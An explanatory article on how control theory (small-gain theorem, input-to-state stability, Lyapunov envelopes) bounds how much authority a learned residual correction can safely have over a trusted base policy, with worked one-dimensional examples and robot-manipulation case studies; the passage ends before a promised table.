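# Preserving a Trusted Base Policy's Safety When a Learned Correction Is Added on Top

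## How a stable feedback loop tolerates a bounded change

A controller, or policy, is a rule that reads the state of a system and picks an action. The state might be the joint angles of a robot arm, the attitude of an aircraft or the conversation so far in a chatbot. The action changes the state, which the policy then reads to pick its next action. Engineers call this cycle the closed loop.

People increasingly use machine learning to improve a policy they already trust. A factory robot keeps its hand-designed controller while a neural network adds a little to each motor command, which is called a residual policy. A language model that already behaves well goes through another round of training, called fine-tuning, which changes its numerical weights. The trusted controller or model is the base policy, and the aim is to preserve its safety. The learned correction is whatever training adds,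 which can be an added action, a blended action or a change of weights. The correction's authority is how far it can move behaviour away from the base policy. A correction with no authority is harmless but useless, while one with unlimited authority is in effect a new policy, so the base policy's safety record no longer applies. Robust control, the branch of control theory that deals with uncertain systems, has had a partial answer since the 1960s to how much authority between these extremes is safe.

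A very small system is enough to see how the answer works:

x(t+1) = 0.8 x(t) + d(t)

Here x is a single number, say the distance of a robot joint from where it should be, and t counts time steps. The factor 0.8 is the loop under the base policy: left alone, the error shrinks by a fifth at every step. The learned correction contributes d, and all anyone knows about it is a limit on its size:

|d(t)| ≤ e |x(t)| + c

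The constant c caps the correction's push when the joint is exactly on target, and the constant gain e is the rate at which that cap grows with the error.

Suppose the base policy multiplies the error by 0.8 at each step, and the correction then adds 0.1, always in the same direction. The error goes from 0.1 to 0.18 to 0.244 and approaches 0.5, because 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + … adds up to 5. So even with a good base policy, the accumulated error can approach five times what the correction adds in one step. If the factor were 1, so that nothing pulled the error back, the error would reach 10 after 100 steps, and with a factor of 1.1 it would reach nearly 13,800.

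*Contraction Theory for Nonlinear Stability Analysis and Learning-based Control* (Tsukamoto, Chung and Slotine, 2021) gives the general version of this contrast. If we know only how fast two nearby trajectories of a loop can separate, the best available bound on the effect of a learned term grows exponentially with time. If the loop is contracting, meaning that any two of its trajectories approach each other exponentially, the bound levels off.

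However, a learned policy whose errors look small can still fail on a stable system. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) studies policies that learn by copying an expert's recorded actions. It constructs problems in which the system is exponentially stable, both on its own and under the expert's control, yet any smooth, deterministic imitator makes errors in operation that exceed the achievable training error by a factor exponential in the number of steps. For discrete actions, such as the words of a text, the known worst-case factor is at most polynomial. The imitator's errors can grow this much, while the stable loop above turned a push of 0.1 into a tolerable 0.5, because an imitator's error reacts to the state and a constant push does not.

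### What "safe" can mean

Engineers and AI researchers use the word "safe" for at least three claims, and a proof of one is no proof of the others.

Stability means that the state settles. The example settles at zero when c = 0 and e is small enough, and into an interval around zero when the cap is positive. Constraint satisfaction means that the state stays in an allowed set at every step, including those before it settles. In *Achieving Performance and Safety in Large Scale Systems with Saturation*, Yu and Ho (2020) require that the state never exceed some x_max, and the action some u_max, under every disturbance up to a stated size. A robot arm that hits someone on its way to the correct final position is stable but has violated its constraint.

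The remaining, statistical claim is that harmful outputs stay rare. This is the usual claim about language models, for which nobody has proved that a given sentence can never appear. In the example, suppose d is independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. The state then varies around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.167, so going beyond 1 is a six-sigma event, with a chance of about two in a billion at any given step. The state still isn't guaranteed to stay within 1, because a loop that runs forever will eventually cross that limit.

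A failure probability also needs a unit, such as per answer or per thousand answers. If each answer from a model independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful answer in a thousand is 63 per cent. Tsukamoto and colleagues prove a bound for learned controllers under random noise that applies to a single moment. The probability that the error reaches a given threshold at that moment is at most a bound on its mean square, divided by the threshold squared. The argument works for many noise distributions, but this generality makes the bound loose. In the bell-curve example it gives about 0.028, more than ten million times the true figure.

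### Gain, Lyapunov functions and input-to-state stability

Gain is the most a system can amplify a signal. *Lecture 5 — Input–output stability*, from LTH, the engineering faculty of Lund University, defines it as the largest possible ratio of the output's size to the input's size, over all inputs. Because a signal is a whole history of values, its size can be measured in different ways. Two common measures are the peak value and the energy, defined here as the square root of the summed squares. In the example, the input is d, the output is x, and the gain is 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 by either measure.

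A Lyapunov function gets at stability from another side. It is an energy-like function of the state, zero at the target and positive elsewhere, and if it decreases along every trajectory the system is stable. For the example the plain distance V = |x| will do. Under the base policy alone V falls by 0.2|x| per step. With the correction in place, the change in V over one step is at most

−0.2|x| + |d| ≤ −(0.2 − e)|x| + c

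If e is below 0.2, the right-hand side is negative whenever |x| exceeds c/(0.2 − e). Beyond that distance the state must move inwards, and once inside it cannot leave. The interval |x| ≤ c/(0.2 − e) is the certified envelope, where the state provably ends up and remains whatever the correction does within its limit. The phrase comes from *Stability-aware Residual Reinforcement Learning Framework for Robotic Manipulator Disturbance Compensation* (Kim, Kwon and colleagues, 2026), which derives a stricter, state-dependent limit for a real arm.

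Real systems are rarely linear, and a nonlinear system that is stable under the base policy alone can become unstable when a bounded correction is added. *The ISS Philosophy as a Unifying Framework for Stability-Like Behavior* (Sontag, 2021) gives the example dx/dt = x + (x² + 1)u, where u is the action. The policy u = −2x/(x² + 1) reduces this to dx/dt = −x, so x decays to zero from any starting point. A residual policy would add a disturbance d to the action, which changes the loop to dx/dt = −x + (x² + 1)d. The disturbance d(t) = 1/√(2t + 2) then drives x to infinity along the curve x(t) = √(2t + 2), even though d starts at only 0.71 and decays to zero. A constant disturbance of 1 drives x to infinity in finite time.

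Input-to-state stability, or ISS, is the property that excludes such cases. A system has it if bounded disturbances produce bounded deviations, with a known relation between their sizes:

|x(t)| ≤ β(|x(0)|, t) + γ(peak of |d|)

The term β depends on the starting point and decays to zero over time. The term γ depends only on the disturbance, growing from zero as the disturbance grows. For the 0.8 loop, β is 0.8ᵗ|x(0)| and γ multiplies the size of the disturbance by 5. Sontag notes in *Input to State Stability and Related Notions* that a stable linear system always satisfies such an estimate, which is why engineers with linear models seldom need the term "input-to-state stability". *Input-to-state stability for discrete-time nonlinear systems* (2002) extends much of the theory from continuous time to discrete-time systems like the example.

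A system is ISS exactly when it has a Lyapunov function, an energy-like function that may rise at a rate set by the size of the input and otherwise falls, as V does in the inequality above. Sontag also presents a second equivalence, which matters more here. A system is ISS exactly when it has a margin of stability, meaning that it stays stable under every added feedback whose size remains below some increasing function of |x|. An ISS base policy therefore always leaves room for some learned correction that reacts to the state. In the example, the bound on the correction's size can be e|x| with any e below 0.2. In general, the theory guarantees only that a margin exists, and its size still has to be computed.

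If the trusted controller is stable but not ISS, Sontag reports that it can be redesigned to be ISS for a broad class of systems. In the example above, subtracting a further x from the action is enough. The loop then becomes dx/dt = −2x − x³ + (x² + 1)d, and far from the target the cubic term outgrows the disturbance term for any bounded d. This redesign changes the base policy itself, so any earlier certification may need to be reviewed.

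Real actuators saturate, which can also destroy ISS. Sontag gives the system dx/dt = −arctan(x) + u, whose pull towards zero never exceeds about 1.57, however large x becomes. A constant input of 2 therefore pushes the state away forever. The state of the 0.8 loop stays finite under a cap of any size only because the loop's pull grows in proportion to the error, and a motor with a maximum torque cannot keep increasing its pull in this way.

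### The small-gain theorem

Zames (1966), in *On the input-output stability of time-varying nonlinear feedback systems Part one*, sought stability conditions that did not require the system to be linear or time-invariant. The first of the paper's three main theorems, now known as the small-gain theorem, is that the closed loop is bounded if the open-loop gain is less than one. In its usual form, two stable systems connected in feedback remain stable if the product of their gains is less than one.

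A signal in the feedback loop goes through one system, then through the other, and comes back to where it started. If it always comes back smaller, the repeated passes die away like echoes and their sum is finite.

The proof takes a few lines. Write ‖x‖ for the size of the signal x up to some time T. Let g₁ be the gain of the base loop from d to x, and let b cover the effect of the starting state. Let g₂ be the gain of the correction from x to d, and c its constant part. Then

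‖x‖ ≤ g₁‖d‖ + b

‖d‖ ≤ g₂‖x‖ + c

Substituting the bound on ‖d‖ into the bound on ‖x‖ gives

‖x‖ ≤ g₁g₂‖x‖ + g₁c + b

and moving the ‖x‖ terms to one side gives

(1 − g₁g₂)‖x‖ ≤ g₁c + b

If g₁g₂ is below one, dividing by the bracket leaves

‖x‖ ≤ (g₁c + b) / (1 − g₁g₂)

The right side does not depend on T, so the bound holds for all time. The proof must first consider only the time up to a finite T because ‖x‖ over all time might be infinite, and subtracting infinity from both sides proves nothing. LTH uses the same argument with outside signals entering at both points of the loop.

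If we measure size by the peak, the example has g₁ = 5 and g₂ = e. The condition 5e < 1 guarantees stability for every e below 0.2. When the system starts from zero, the bound becomes 5c/(1 − 5e), which equals the Lyapunov bound c/(0.2 − e).

The derivation above does not assume linearity, so the correction can be a deep network, have memory, and change while it learns, provided its gain stays below the limit. The theorem is well suited to learned corrections because it requires only a bound on how large the network's output can get relative to its input.

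The base policy determines how large the correction's gain can be. If the base loop multiplies the error by a at each step, for some a between 0 and 1, its gain is 1/(1 − a) and the correction may have any gain below 1 − a. A fast controller with a = 0.5 allows a correction gain below 0.5, while a slow one with a = 0.95 allows only one below 0.05. In *Robust Online Control with Model Misspecification*, Chen, Ghai and colleagues (2021) prescribe designing the closed loop to have a small gain in order to make it robust.

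The factor of 0.8 comes from a model, and the real system will differ somewhat from that model, a difference known as model mismatch. If the true factor is 0.85, the threshold for e drops from 0.2 to 0.15. A correction with e = 0.1 and c = 0.1 would then have an envelope of 2 instead of the 1 the designer calculated. Model mismatch and the learned correction use up the same margin, so a designer who gives all of it to the correction leaves none for errors in the model.

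### Sufficient, and often too strict

The theorem gives a sufficient condition, but a loop that fails it may still be stable, because gain measures the size of a signal and ignores its sign and timing. For example, the correction d = −0.5x has a gain of 0.5, which makes the product of the gains 2.5, so the theorem does not guarantee stability. Yet the loop is now x(t+1) = 0.3 x(t), which settles much faster than before. Corrections of the form −kx leave the example stable for every k up to 1.8, nine times the small-gain limit, because they push against the error. Useful corrections will often be of this kind, since they are presumably trained to reduce errors.

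Conservatism is the gap between the authority that a proof allows and the authority that would in fact be safe. LTH measures it on a standard loop, a linear system of gain 2 with a feedback that opposes the output and has a slope between 0 and K. The small-gain theorem certifies stability for K below 1/2. The circle criterion, which also uses the sign of the feedback and the linear part's response at each frequency, certifies it for K below 4. If the feedback is known to be exactly Ky, Nyquist's criterion, an exact test for linear loops, certifies it for every K from zero upwards. The linear part is the same in all three cases, but more is known about the feedback each time. A correction that responds only to a model's prediction errors can likewise avoid the plain small-gain limit because of how it is connected to the loop.

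Chen and colleagues give a case where the small-gain argument is extremely conservative. Their controller must learn an n-dimensional linear system while running it, and the true system deviates from linearity by up to h times the size of the state. An earlier lower bound shows that any such controller has a gain that grows exponentially with n, so the small-gain argument tolerates an h of order 1/Mⁿ at best, where M limits the strength of the unknown dynamics. Their own algorithm tolerates h up to 1/(12√n), whatever M is. With n = 10 and M = 2, and ignoring unknown constants, their algorithm tolerates an h of 0.026, compared with 0.001 for the small-gain argument. The algorithm needs independent control over every dimension of the state, which many robots lack. Its guaranteed gain is also still exponential in n, so a disturbance may grow enormously before the loop brings it under control.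 The loop is strictly stable, but I doubt it would be safe for people nearby.

The small-gain bound is harder to criticize as conservative when the correction is unknown. In the example, if e is 0.2 or more, the correction d = ex stops the error from shrinking by pushing it outwards as hard as the limit permits. So 0.2 is the exact threshold for the class of all corrections with gain up to e. *The Necessity of the Small-Gain Theorem for Time-Varying and Nonlinear Systems* shows far more generally that a modified small-gain condition is necessary as well as sufficient for stability against whole classes of nonlinear, time-varying perturbations. Planning for the worst case is reasonable while a network is still training, because it could become almost any member of its class, but it is probably too pessimistic for a finished network that someone can inspect.

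### A cap and a gain are different kinds of authority

Both c and e limit how far the correction can move the system, but they behave quite differently. The table shows the example for four values of e. The speed column assumes a correction that starts from x = 0 and always pushes outwards as hard as allowed.

| Gain e | Envelope with c = 0.1 | Envelope with c = 0.2 | Steps to get halfway to the envelope | Largest cap that keeps \|x\| ≤ 1 |
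|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 4 | 0.2 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 2 | 7 | 0.1 |
| 0.15 | 2 | 4 | 14 | 0.05 |
| 0.19 | 10 | 20 | 69 | 0.01 |

The envelope is proportional to the cap at any gain, so overshooting the cap by ten per cent makes the envelope ten per cent larger. The envelope grows increasingly fast as the gain e rises. It doubles as e goes from 0 to 0.1, grows fivefold from 0.15 to 0.19, and grows without limit as e approaches 0.2. Overshooting a gain of 0.19 by ten per cent takes it past 0.2, where there is no envelope.

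High gain is also easy to miss in testing. At e = 0.19 and c = 0.1, the worst correction takes the state to only 0.96 after ten steps, so a ten-step trial would show no problem. The state passes 1 on the eleventh step and continues toward 10.

Constraint satisfaction is a stricter requirement than stability. Suppose the allowed set is |x| ≤ 1. From the edge, at x = 1, the correction can push the state as far as 0.8 + e + c, so staying inside requires e + c ≤ 0.2. The pair e = 0.15 and c = 0.1 passes the stability test comfortably but fails this one, since a single step can carry the state from 1 to 1.05. A larger gain e leaves room for only a smaller cap c, and the tradeoff depends on the size of the allowed set. For a set |x| ≤ X the condition is eX + c ≤ 0.2X, so in a wide set the cap matters little and the limit is almost entirely on the gain.

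In the general theory, Tsukamoto and colleagues also assume that the learned term is no larger than a constant plus a multiple of the tracking error, written here as e|x| + c. For a loop that contracts at rate α, their bound on the eventual error is c/(α − e). In more than one dimension, a loop may shrink errors only under a measure of distance that counts some directions more heavily than others. If the stretch between directions is a factor s, the bound becomes sc/(α − se). With α = 0.2, c = 0.1 and e = 0.05, the bound is 0.67 when s = 1 and 2 when s = 2.

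The distinction also explains how imitators can fail on a stable system. Suppose an expert holds the state of the example at exactly zero, so that every demonstration shows x = 0. An imitator whose error is d = 0.3x matches the expert perfectly on that data, but its gain is above the threshold. The loop is now x(t+1) = 1.1 x(t), and a displacement of one thousandth grows to nearly 14 in a hundred steps. Simchowitz and colleagues construct a subtler case, in which an imitator cannot tell from the demonstrations which of two systems it is controlling, and the policy that suits either system makes the other unstable. In both cases, data from a narrow set of states gives little information about how the policy reacts just outside it. Simchowitz and colleagues also prove that plain copying works well when the demonstrations are sufficiently spread out.

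In their simulation of a hard but stable system, taking random actions or no action initially produced larger errors than the policies learned from the expert. Those errors did not accumulate, and both approaches eventually outperformed every learned policy. Random actions ignore the state, so they behave like a correction with a capped size and no gain.

A cap's main practical advantage is that it is easy to enforce. Clipping the network's output at ±c guarantees |d| ≤ c whatever the network has learned, so the state in the example ends up within 5c of zero. A low training error gives no similar guarantee about e. However, clipping only keeps the state within its envelope and doesn't ensure that it settles at the target. Suppose the network computes 0.5x and the result is clipped at 0.1. Close to the target, the loop multiplies errors by 1.3, so any small disturbance drives the joint to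 one side until it stops 0.5 from the target, at the edge of its envelope. With c = 0 and any e below 0.2, the state always returns to zero, even though the correction has no fixed maximum size.

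## Robots whose corrections are capped by hand

The simplest way to limit a learned correction is to clip it at a fixed limit. Robotics researchers do this routinely and usually choose the limit by trial. In *SwingRL* (2026), for example, a conventional controller lowers a load on a cable and damps its swing, and a neural network adds a velocity correction. The vertical part of that correction must stay below the controller's nominal descent speed, so it can slow a full-speed descent almost to a halt but cannot reverse it.

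The practice goes back to two papers from 2018, neither of which relied on such a cap.

### A fixed controller plus a learned action

Johannink, Bahl and colleagues (2018), in *Residual Reinforcement Learning for Robot Control*, gave a robot arm the job of inserting a block between two others that stood on a table, without tipping them over. Conventional controllers are good at moving a gripper to a point. They are bad at contact and friction, which are hard to model. So the team divided the work:

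u = π_H(robot) + π_θ(robot, blocks)

Here u is the command, π_H is a hand-designed controller that uses only the robot's own state, and π_θ is a neural network that also uses information about the blocks. The network learns by reinforcement learning, or trial and error guided by a numerical reward. The reward decreased as the distance from the goal grew and as the standing blocks tilted.

When the blocks were aligned, the hand-designed controller succeeded in all 20 trials, both alone and with the learned correction added. When the blocks were misaligned, it succeeded in 2 of 20 trials alone and 15 of 20 with the correction. After about three hours of training on the real arm, the network had learned to nudge the blocks gently into place. It also learned to cancel a constant bias that the researchers added to the commands.

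Johannink and colleagues observe that a well-designed π_H makes the robot's tracking error decay exponentially if one neglects the learned controller. This is true, but it only covers the case where the correction has no effect on the robot. They also point out that the two halves of the sum can't be treated separately, since the learned action moves the robot and the robot moves the blocks. The compliant low-level controller underneath, which the team had built to tolerate contact, probably protected the hardware.

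*Residual Policy Learning* (Silver, Allen and colleagues, 2018) independently proposed the same sum and tested it on six simulated manipulation tasks. It treats the base policy π as part of the environment. The learner picks an action a and the simulator executes π(s) + a, so any standard reinforcement learning algorithm can learn the correction without knowing how π works. This resembles the small-gain picture in control engineering, though Silver and colleagues don't compute any gains.

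They do initialize the last layer of the network to zero, a precaution that became standard, so that the combined policy is exactly the base policy on the first step of training. They say they want learning never to make a good initial policy worse.

A controller tuned for a high-friction block succeeded about 45 per cent of the time on a slippery one, and by the end of training the correction had raised this to 100 per cent. On a task where the robot must drag a block with a hook while its position readings are noisy, success rose from roughly 15 to 80 per cent. But across experiments, performance fell early in training before it recovered. Silver and colleagues attribute the fall to the critic, a second network that estimates how good each action is and whose estimates guide the policy's training. A badly trained critic makes a good policy worse, so they let the critic train alone for a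 while before the policy starts to change. Lengthening this period made the drop smaller.

So a zero start limits the correction only at the moment training begins. In a simulator the early drop wastes some computing time, but on a real machine it could break a gripper, and nothing in a zero-initialised network prevents that. The initial controllers in these experiments were also often poor, with success rates between 15 and 55 per cent on the five tasks that measured success, and the experiments were not designed to preserve a safety record.

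### A cap in proportion to the base controller's output

In industrial motion control, engineers tune a conventional controller to stay stable across many operating conditions, and accept that it is not optimal in any of them. *Adaptive control of a mechatronic system using constrained residual reinforcement learning* (2021) uses reinforcement learning to adjust this base controller's output, relying on its robustness to tolerate the adjustments. To keep them within what the controller can tolerate, the paper proposes a relative constraint that limits each correction to some fraction of the controller's current output.

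The paper uses Lyapunov theory to prove stability for a broad class of mechatronic closed loops. Its experiments use a slider-crank, which turns a motor's rotation into a piston's back-and-forth motion, to examine how the constraint affects safety during learning and performance afterward. *Optimizing Cascaded Control of Mechatronic Systems through Constrained Residual Reinforcement Learning* (Staessens, Lefebvre and Crevecoeur, 2023) applies the idea to cascaded controllers, in which one controller's output is the next one's target.

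The one-number loop from the previous section is enough to show what a relative cap does. Write the joint and its controller separately:

x(t+1) = a x(t) + u(t), with base action −k x(t) and a − k = 0.8

If the correction d is capped at a fraction ρ of the base action, then |d| ≤ ρk|x|. This is a pure gain limit, with e = ρk and c = 0, so the earlier Lyapunov argument applies and the error shrinks at every step as long as ρk is below 0.2. For a controller like this one, a relative cap amounts to letting the network raise or lower the controller's gain by up to a fraction ρ, a change that control engineers have long checked for.

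The permitted percentage depends on how much control effort the base controller needs. The four joints below all have a loop factor of 0.8 under the base policy.

| Joint with the controller switched off | a | k | Relative cap must stay below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drifts back to the target | 0.9 | 0.1 | 200% |
| Stays where it is | 1 | 0.2 | 100% |
| Drifts away | 1.2 | 0.4 | 50% |
| Falls away fast | 1.8 | 1 | 20% |

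A cap of 30 per cent would be comfortable on the first three machines and dangerous on the last. How quickly errors shrink in normal operation is not enough to tell these machines apart.

A relative cap goes to zero when the base controller's output does. At the target that output is zero, so the network can't add a correction and the joint settles exactly where it should, which a fixed cap cannot ensure.

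The relative cap loses its advantage when something else pushes on the joint. Suppose the joint that stays where it is also carries a constant load that adds 0.1 to its error at every step. The base controller alone comes to rest at an error of 0.5, where its push of 0.2 × 0.5 balances the load. With a relative cap of 50 per cent, the best correction reduces the error to 0.33 and the worst raises it to 1. With a fixed cap of 0.1, the worst correction also raises the error to 1, but the best cancels the load and brings the error to zero. The relative cap can't bring the error to zero because the controller's push and the correction both shrink towards zero near the target, while the load stays the same. The biased commands in the experiments of Johannink and colleagues were a load of this kind.

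The block task would probably also suffer if a designer applied a relative cap to each direction separately. A controller that moves the gripper straight down commands almost no sideways motion, so the cap would leave the network almost no authority to nudge a block sideways. The task consists almost entirely of such nudges.

A relative cap can also be lax when the robot is at rest. A motor that holds a weight in place with 10 newton-metres of torque has a large output and no error, so a 20 per cent cap lets the network change the torque by up to 2 newton-metres while the arm is exactly on target. How strict the cap is at rest depends on the base controller's output there, so it has to be checked for each machine.

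### Constants chosen task by task

Most current work on robot manipulation uses a fixed cap on the correction, and the base policy is now usually a neural network trained to imitate demonstrations. *Policy Decorator* (Yuan, Mu and colleagues, 2024) freezes such a network and trains a small second one to correct its actions. It squashes each component of the second network's output into the range from −1 to 1, multiplies it by a constant α and adds it to the base action. The paper tests two types of base policy, Behavior Transformer and Diffusion Policy, on eight simulated tasks.

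| Task | Base policy | α |
|---|---|---|
| Stack one cube on another | Behavior Transformer | 0.03 |
| Turn a faucet, seen through cameras | Diffusion Policy | 0.05 |
| Insert a peg with 3 mm clearance | Diffusion Policy | 0.1 |
| Push a swivel chair | Either | 0.2 |
| Insert a peg with 3 mm clearance | Behavior Transformer | 0.3 |
| Reorient a pen in the hand, seen through cameras | Diffusion Policy | 0.8 |

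Yuan and colleagues typically set the cap by starting from the size of the actions in the demonstrations and adjusting a little. This is a sensible way to find a useful correction, but it doesn't estimate how large a correction the base policy can tolerate. The cap for the same peg task is three times larger with one base policy than with the other.

The constants are also hard to compare. An action in the cube task is a small change in the gripper's position, in the chair task it includes joint velocities, and in the pen task it is a set of absolute joint angles. The cap applies to each component of the action, so a correction with more components can have a greater total length. The chair robot's actions have 20 components, and if all of them are at the limit of 0.2, the correction has a total length of about 0.9. The cube robot's actions have four, and its correction can reach a length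 of only 0.06.

In the experiments, changing α mainly affects learning. If α is too small, the final success rate may suffer because the network can't make the corrections the task needs. If α is too large, training takes much longer. Between these extremes, the final success rate was similar across a wide range of values, from 0.1 to 0.5 on the chair task and from 0.03 to 0.1 on the cube task.

Yuan and colleagues also limit how often the correction acts during training. At each step, the robot adds the correction to the base policy's action with probability ε and uses the base policy alone otherwise. ε rises from 0 to 1 over H steps, and they set H between 30,000 and 8 million, depending on the task. When H was too small, training could fail completely.

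The cap and the schedule are needed because the robot gets a reward only when it completes the task. If a randomly initialised correction has too much authority, every attempt fails and the learner never sees a success to learn from. With the cap and the schedule, the method reached near-perfect success on all the tasks when it had access to the exact state of the simulation. Without them, residual learning improved the Diffusion Policy on three of the six tasks and did badly on top of the Behavior Transformer. These results are clear evidence that the cap helps training, but not that it provides a safety margin.

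Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Value Learning Efficient in Residual Reinforcement Learning?*, reused these constants, which they call λ, and investigated why training was still slow. They attribute this partly to the cap itself. The critic receives the sum of the base action and a correction scaled down to a tenth or so, and it has difficulty learning what the correction contributes. Rescaling the signals inside the critic, a common technique called layer normalisation, solved most of this problem. They tested λ at 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, and found that the peg task failed almost entirely at every value without normalisation, while performance with it was stable across the range.

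Their full method first collects 20,000 steps of experience from the base policy alone. The method reached 90 per cent success on the peg task about six times faster than *Policy Decorator*, without a gradual schedule. So poor critics caused at least some of the trouble that earlier work had attributed to corrections with too much freedom.

One of their side experiments is more informative about safety than the main results. While gathering that initial experience, they tried adding random noise to the base policy's actions, with a standard deviation of 0.1 to match the usual λ. Training then collapsed entirely on the peg task but held up much better on the chair task. The noise also lowered the base policy's success rate during collection, by an amount that depended on the task. The noise matches the cap only loosely, since about a third of normally distributed draws lie more than one standard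 deviation from zero. Still, noise of roughly the size the cap permits was enough to ruin training on one of the tasks. The trained correction helps at that size because training gave it a useful direction, which the cap does not control.

### Correcting only where the base policy is unsure

A single constant treats every state alike. Dodeja, Schmeckpeper and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating Residual Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty Estimation*, switch the correction on only where the base policy is uncertain:

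action = base action, if uncertainty < τ

action = base action + correction, otherwise

They measure uncertainty in two ways, by the distance from the current state to the nearest state in the demonstrations and by the disagreement among several base policies they trained for the same task.

The threshold τ starts at U and decays exponentially, as τ = U·exp(−step/D). For a simulated kitchen task with the distance measure, U is 0.0025 and D is 200,000 steps, so the threshold falls to 5 per cent of its starting value after 600,000 steps. Across tasks, D ranges from 75,000 to a million steps. U ranges from a millionth to 0.0025 for distance and from 0.2 to 0.5 for disagreement, but the two measures use unrelated scales.

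The ablations show a direct tradeoff between protection and improvement. When Dodeja and colleagues held the threshold constant, the robot could not improve much on the base policy. When they let the threshold decay only to a positive minimum, success levelled off below what full decay achieved. Decaying it too fast made performance drop so badly that training had difficulty recovering. Values of D between 300,000 and 500,000 worked about equally well.

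They also compared their method with *Policy Decorator*, for which they tried caps from 0.05 to 0.5, and theirs performed better on most tasks. However, their method's performance usually dipped early on. On a camera-image version of one task, the success rate of residual learning without the uncertainty gate fell to zero before recovering.

Early in training, uncertainty gating works somewhat like a safety mechanism because it leaves the base policy alone in familiar states. But τ ends at zero, and from then on the correction acts everywhere. The gate also doesn't limit the size of the correction. And it relies on the base policy being right whenever it is confident, an assumption that failed on two kitchen datasets that include a lot of undirected play. The robot was often in familiar states where the demonstrations had not been doing anything useful. On these datasets, gating by disagreement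 improved on the base policy, but gating by distance did not.

A further safety problem is that the gate gives the learned correction authority in unfamiliar states first. The base policy most needs help in those states, but its past record there is also least informative about what a disturbance will do.

### What the number has to be compared with

A hand-set cap guarantees that each component of every action stays within α of the corresponding component of the base action. Predicting where the robot will end up also requires knowing how the base loop responds to a sequence of these deviations.

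In the cube task, each action changes the gripper's position, and an episode lasts up to 200 steps. If the base policy did nothing to compensate, a correction that always pushed in the same direction at its limit would shift the gripper by up to 200 times the cap. The base policy presumably compensates to some extent, but how much has to be measured. The usual base policies are unlikely to compensate well. Yuan and colleagues motivate their method by noting that small errors in imitation policies accumulate until the robot reaches states that no demonstration covered. For such a policy, the gain from disturbances to deviations may be very large or even infinite.

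Clipping also doesn't limit how quickly the correction may change. A network limited to ±α can jump from one extreme to the other at every step. A real arm bends and vibrates, and it can respond far more strongly to shaking than to a steady push. A safe cap computed from a model of a rigid arm will not account for this. In the loop with factor 0.8, for example, a correction that alternates between +0.1 and −0.1 moves the state by less than 0.06, compared with 0.5 for a steady push. *Predict the Swing, Match the Speed* (2026), on a robot that joins hanging lengths of pipe, lists unsmoothed actions that make the hardware vibrate as a well-documented pitfall of learned corrections, and reports the same problem in its own project.

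For a conventional controller on a well-understood machine, an engineer can often supply the missing knowledge from the design. The 2021 work on mechatronic systems does this for a whole class of loops. *Learned Lyapunov Certificates for Safe Residual Reinforcement Learning on Euler–Lagrange Systems* (Cirrincione and Fagiolini, 2026) goes further by passing each bounded correction through a filter that enforces a Lyapunov condition. For an imitation policy, the easiest substitute is to run the base policy against deliberately bad corrections before training, including steady pushes, rapid alternation and pushes that grow with the error, all at the full size of the cap. A failure would show that the cap is unsafe, but a pass would not prove it safe, since the tester may not have found the worst correction. The noise experiment on the peg task suggests that some caps now in use would fail.

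## A robot arm whose correction is limited by a stability proof

Unlike a hand-set cap, the limit that Kim and colleagues place on the learned correction depends on how much disturbance the base policy can absorb. For a six-joint arm with a conventional controller, they estimate how strongly the controller corrects errors and derive from this how much torque a neural network may add. The network can add no torque while the arm is close to its reference, and the limit rises as the error grows.

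### The arm and its learned torque

The base policy has two parts. One is a model predictive controller. Fifty times a second, it uses a model of the arm to plan a short sequence of torques that minimises a cost, starting from the arm's current state, and applies only the first step of the plan. The cost consists mainly of the gripper's distance from its target, with smaller penalties for joint speed and torque.

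The other part is a disturbance observer. It calculates the torques that would account for the arm's measured motion and subtracts the torques the controller commanded. The difference is an estimate of everything the model leaves out, such as friction or an unexpected load, and the controller cancels it. The calculation needs joint accelerations, which are noisy, so the observer smooths its estimate. Smoothing weakens the estimate's response to disturbances faster than about 1.8 cycles per second and makes the estimate lag behind slower ones.

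The learned correction is a set of six joint torques meant to cancel the part of the disturbance that the observer misses. Kim and colleagues trained the network in a simulator, where the true disturbance is known, and rewarded it mainly for matching that part. The training disturbances included oscillating torques of 0.2 to 2 newton-metres (N·m), knocks of 2 to 8 N·m and payloads of up to 3 kg.

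The observer also handles most of any constant load, which a relative cap would keep the correction from fully cancelling.

### Deriving the limit

The tracking error x has twelve components, which are the angle error (in radians) and speed error (in radians per second) of each joint. |x| is the length of x as a vector. The Lyapunov function V(x) is the lowest total cost that the predictive controller can achieve from x.

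Kim and colleagues assume that V falls by at least c_x|x|² per step when there is no disturbance, and that an uncancelled torque d adds at most γ₀|d|. Together these give

change in V ≤ −c_x|x|² + γ₀|d|

This has the standard form of an ISS condition in discrete time, as Kuntz and Rawlings (2024), in *Beyond inherent robustness*, state it.

The designer picks a radius r within which the error should settle. At |x| = r the controller's pull is c_x r², which balances a disturbance of up to c_x r²/γ₀. In the proof, this amount is the margin for any disturbance the observer misses.

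Next comes the correction. The network may be wrong, so suppose it pushes in the same direction as the disturbance. The two together are then no larger than c_x r²/γ₀ + |correction|. V cannot rise as long as γ₀ times this sum stays below the controller's pull:

c_x r² + γ₀|correction| ≤ c_x|x|²

Solving for the correction gives the limit:

|correction| ≤ (c_x/γ₀)(|x|² − r²)

Inside the radius r the right-hand side is negative, so the limit is zero. If the network's correction exceeds the limit, the controller shrinks all six torques by the same factor, which keeps the correction's direction. This takes almost no computing time.

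The constants are c_x = 9.65, γ₀ = 2.02 and r = 0.05. At an error of 0.1, which Kim and colleagues treat as typical of a transient, the limit is 4.78 × (0.01 − 0.0025), or about 0.04 N·m. The disturbances the network is supposed to cancel reach 1 N·m or more, so the proof limits the network to a few per cent of the torque it needs.

The limit is so small because it rests on two worst-case assumptions. First, Kim and colleagues set c_x near the low end of the pulls they recorded in simulation and γ₀ near the high end of the sensitivities, so the formula treats every state as one where the controller pulls weakly and a disturbance does the most damage, although these are generally different states. Second, the derivation assumes that the correction adds fully to the disturbance, while training pushes the network to counteract it.

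The radius r can't be much smaller either, because sensor noise would then often be enough to give the network authority. In training, the noise on each joint's speed has a standard deviation of 0.02 radians per second. Over six joints, this noise alone gives a typical |x| of about 0.05 when the arm is tracking perfectly.

### What the relaxed limit costs

A correction of 0.04 N·m is hardly worth training, so Kim and colleagues multiply the limit by 3.5 and add a ceiling of 3.0 N·m. The table gives the limit before and after these changes, calculated from their constants.

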